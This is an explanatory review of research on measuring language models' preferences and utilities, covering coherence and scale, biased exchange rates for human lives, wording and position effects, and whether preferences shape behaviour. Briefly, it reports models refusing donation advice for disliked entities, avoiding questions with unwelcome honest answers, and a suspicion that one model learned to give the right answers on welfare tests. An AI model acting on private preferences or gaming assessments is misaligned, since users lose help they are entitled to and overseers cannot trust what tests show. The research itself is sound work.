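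### Coherence and model size

Larger models gave more decisive answers and contradicted themselves less. Random answers would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' answers did so in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better, and these models' utility for a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require. Mazeika and colleagues mostly plotted these trends against scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the trends describe capability as much as size.

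The models' free-form answers also tended to match their fitted utilities. One question was which painting the model would save from a museum fire. Across the questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

The most alarming results concern the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

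U = a × ln N + b.

If two countries have the same a, saving one person in the first is worth as much as saving exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) people in the second. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives.

Such a ratio can look more extreme than the model's choices. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 1.15 higher for Japan than for the United States, and the noise on each outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then 10, but the model would choose one Japanese person over one American only 79% of the time. If the number of people has little effect on the model's choices, a is low, which makes the ratio larger.

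### Do the answers depend on wording and order?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. But a correlation over a varied list can stay high even if the ranking of options changes within a narrow group, such as people of different nationalities.

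The original prompt is also ambiguous, because it offers a choice between saving people from one group and saving people from another without saying that the others will die. A critic reran the experiment on religions with GPT-4o and found that its choices implied one atheist life was worth 5.9 Christian lives. When each option also stated who would die, the ratio fell to 1.4.

Mazeika replied that the prompts deliberately present pieces of news for the model to judge against an assumed baseline, so the new wording describes different states of the world. Mazeika also agreed that a model has no single utility function, and reported that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering. The rerun is one person's informal experiment, but Mazeika conceded its main point. The ranking may stay the same when the wording changes, but the exchange rates change too easily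 to be treated as a measure of how much a model values a life.

The order of the options can also affect the choice. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always pick A" is how the model expresses indifference. They support this by showing that utilities fit the model's choices much better after averaging over both orders.

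A simple bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern, though, because it would determine the answer only when the model had no strong preference. Averaging would also improve the fit in that case. The correction for estimating utilities is the same under either explanation, but without it, researchers can mistake the bias for incoherence.

Position bias can affect the measured relationship between a model's capability and the consistency of its choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices between questions to answer and between work tasks, and found fewer cycles in the choices of more capable models. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67, but it weakened to −0.60 when they left out the six models with the strongest position bias. For the work tasks, the correlation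 among the 13 models without a strong bias was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues prefer the results with all the models included, because contradictory choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict how a model will behave when it sees each pair once, but if the aim is to infer the model's objective, it's better to remove a bias unrelated to the options.

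### Does the forced choice create the preference?

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't reply that it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in described scenarios. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions removed weak preferences, and the remaining ranking matched the forced choices in the scenarios much better.

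Allowing neutral answers in the scenarios instead lowered the correlation between the two rankings to around zero or below. Many models consistently chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference", so some of the apparent agreement existed only because the models had to choose. However, developers often train models to avoid taking sides, so "Depends" may be a cautious reply from a model that does lean one way.

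Another way to test whether a forced choice reflects a real preference is to improve one of the options. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer a better version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. A second model checked that the versions were in a clear order. They compared the original and its six variations with the same 30 other statements. An outcome's win rate against any one statement should never fall as the outcome improves.

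Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these sequences passed. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are.

The pass rate is hard to interpret because a sequence fails if it dips even slightly but passes if it stays flat. A model that rejects all seven versions in favour of the other statement therefore passes without responding to the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its sequences had a statistically clear trend, the lowest share of any configuration. A version of GLM-4.5 without chat training passed only 10.1% of the time, yet 87.4% of its sequences had a clear trend. The models generally respond to improvements, but too irregularly to support precise claims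 about the trade-offs they would make.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that the pass rate didn't rise steadily with size among three versions of GPT-5.4. Without reasoning, the smallest passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. This doesn't refute the earlier trend, which covered models from under 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models tested with and without it, and lowered it in GLM-4.5.

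### Role-play and trained replies

A language model can also answer as somebody else. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. The utilities inferred from its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. A consistent set of answers may therefore reflect a role the model is playing, and the helpful assistant that users normally meet could be one such role.

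Developers can also change a model's answers by training it. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 comparisons to answer like a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new comparisons rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5's welfare relies on the model's answers to test questions, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, suspects that the model has become better at giving the right answers.

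A learned reply can still reflect an objective, since people learn many of their preferences too. To judge whether it does, researchers can check whether the preference it expresses also guides the model's behaviour outside the test.

A model's internal activity could help reveal its objective. Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict an outcome's utility from this activity, and that this worked better in larger models. But as *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* points out, such a formula might only detect that a task is a maths problem, which the model prefers. The post proposes changing the context so that the model prefers different tasks. The formula should still predict the model's preferences if it measures how the model evaluates tasks, but not if it only detects what kind of task each one is.

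### Choosing a task and then doing it

AI developers also ask their models to choose between tasks, as Anthropic did in the welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of that part of the assessment, the company compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs. In all the models it tested, the best predictors of a preference were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's choices had the strongest correlation with difficulty, and it was the first model with a significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy.

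Developers train models to be helpful and harmless, so the first two preferences may be replies the models learned in training. Preferences about difficulty and autonomy are less obvious targets of training, though they might be side effects of it.

*Do LLMs have stable preferences*, an outside replication, explains that in an earlier test of Claude 4, Anthropic also let the model opt out and gave the opt-out a rating of zero. A negative rating then means that the model would usually opt out rather than do the task, whereas a low rating in a test without an opt-out means only that the model prefers other tasks.

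Wang, Lobanova and colleagues required each model to name its choice on the first line and then carry it out. In one experiment, the model chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. At the same output length, models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this gap was larger in more capable models. A general preference for writing less can't explain the gap.

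In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The pooled estimate implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Nearly every model's favourite category was "leisure", a set of questions designed to elicit what models write when they can write anything. But a language model wrote the leisure questions, while Quora users wrote those in the other categories. Since the models also preferred well-written questions, some of their preference for leisure questions may be about style.

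Having to do the chosen task makes the choice less hypothetical, but the task isn't necessarily a burden. Sorting 160 words is a burden to a person who finds it boring. The experiment is partly meant to test whether it is a burden to a model.

### Do preferred outcomes change what a model does?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model would do better work to bring about an outcome it had said it preferred. They first repeated the pairwise procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, with separate lists for religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices, so these models also gave consistent answers.

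Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that its work was a competition entry and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. They ran each task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect better work.

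| Change to the prompt | Compared with | How often its entry won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models could do better work when asked, but a preferred outcome made little or no difference to the quality of their work. This is strong evidence against a large effect, because the test covered 8,400 pairs of entries and used each model's own ranking.

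An important limit of the test is that every outcome in three of the four lists saved lives, so a model that cared about saving lives would have had a reason to write well even for the low-ranked outcome. The harmful outcomes show that consequences can affect a model's work, since the entries got worse even after Zhou and Ackerman removed open refusals. This change in quality may be a trained response, because they chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose.

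Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that the answer depends on the behaviour. At the UK AI Security Institute, they asked five models to compare 72 entities to which a user might donate, and then tested the models in separate conversations:

- **Advice.** The ranking of entities in the models' donation advice had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with their stated preferences.
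- **Refusals.** All five models refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less.
- **Reading questions.** When correct answers would earn money for an entity, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one tended to do worse and two showed no clear effect. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%.
- **Longer tasks.** On research and hacking tasks, preferences had no detectable effect, but the test was too small to rule out a modest one.

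The advice is the weakest evidence of an objective, despite the high correlations, because asking which entity a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The refusals are more informative, since nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may override preferences when a model works on a user's task. They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so they didn't test whether a model would pursue a preference deliberately.

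Games provide another way to check inferred preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to a model's answers and uses them to predict its choices in the last round of a game, when the model no longer has to plan ahead. The predictions and the choices differed most consistently in how much money the model ended up with.

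A learner can also infer a model's objective from its decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely various facts are and what it would decide, then find the loss function that best explains its decisions. This separates the model's beliefs from its objective, which asking it which states of the world it prefers can't do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues report that this study found only moderate coherence.

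### What a good fit shows

A good fit proves little on its own, as a control by Slama and colleagues shows. They asked the models to rank the same entities alphabetically, and the models did so almost perfectly. A utility function that gives higher values to names earlier in the alphabet would fit these answers very well and contain no cycles, but that would be no evidence that the models want people to donate to entities with such names.

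A good fit therefore shows that a model applies a consistent standard to the questions it is asked. An objective that drives behaviour should also predict what the model does when it isn't asked about its preferences. The fitted utilities predict refusals to give donation advice, but so far they have mostly failed to predict the quality of the model's work.
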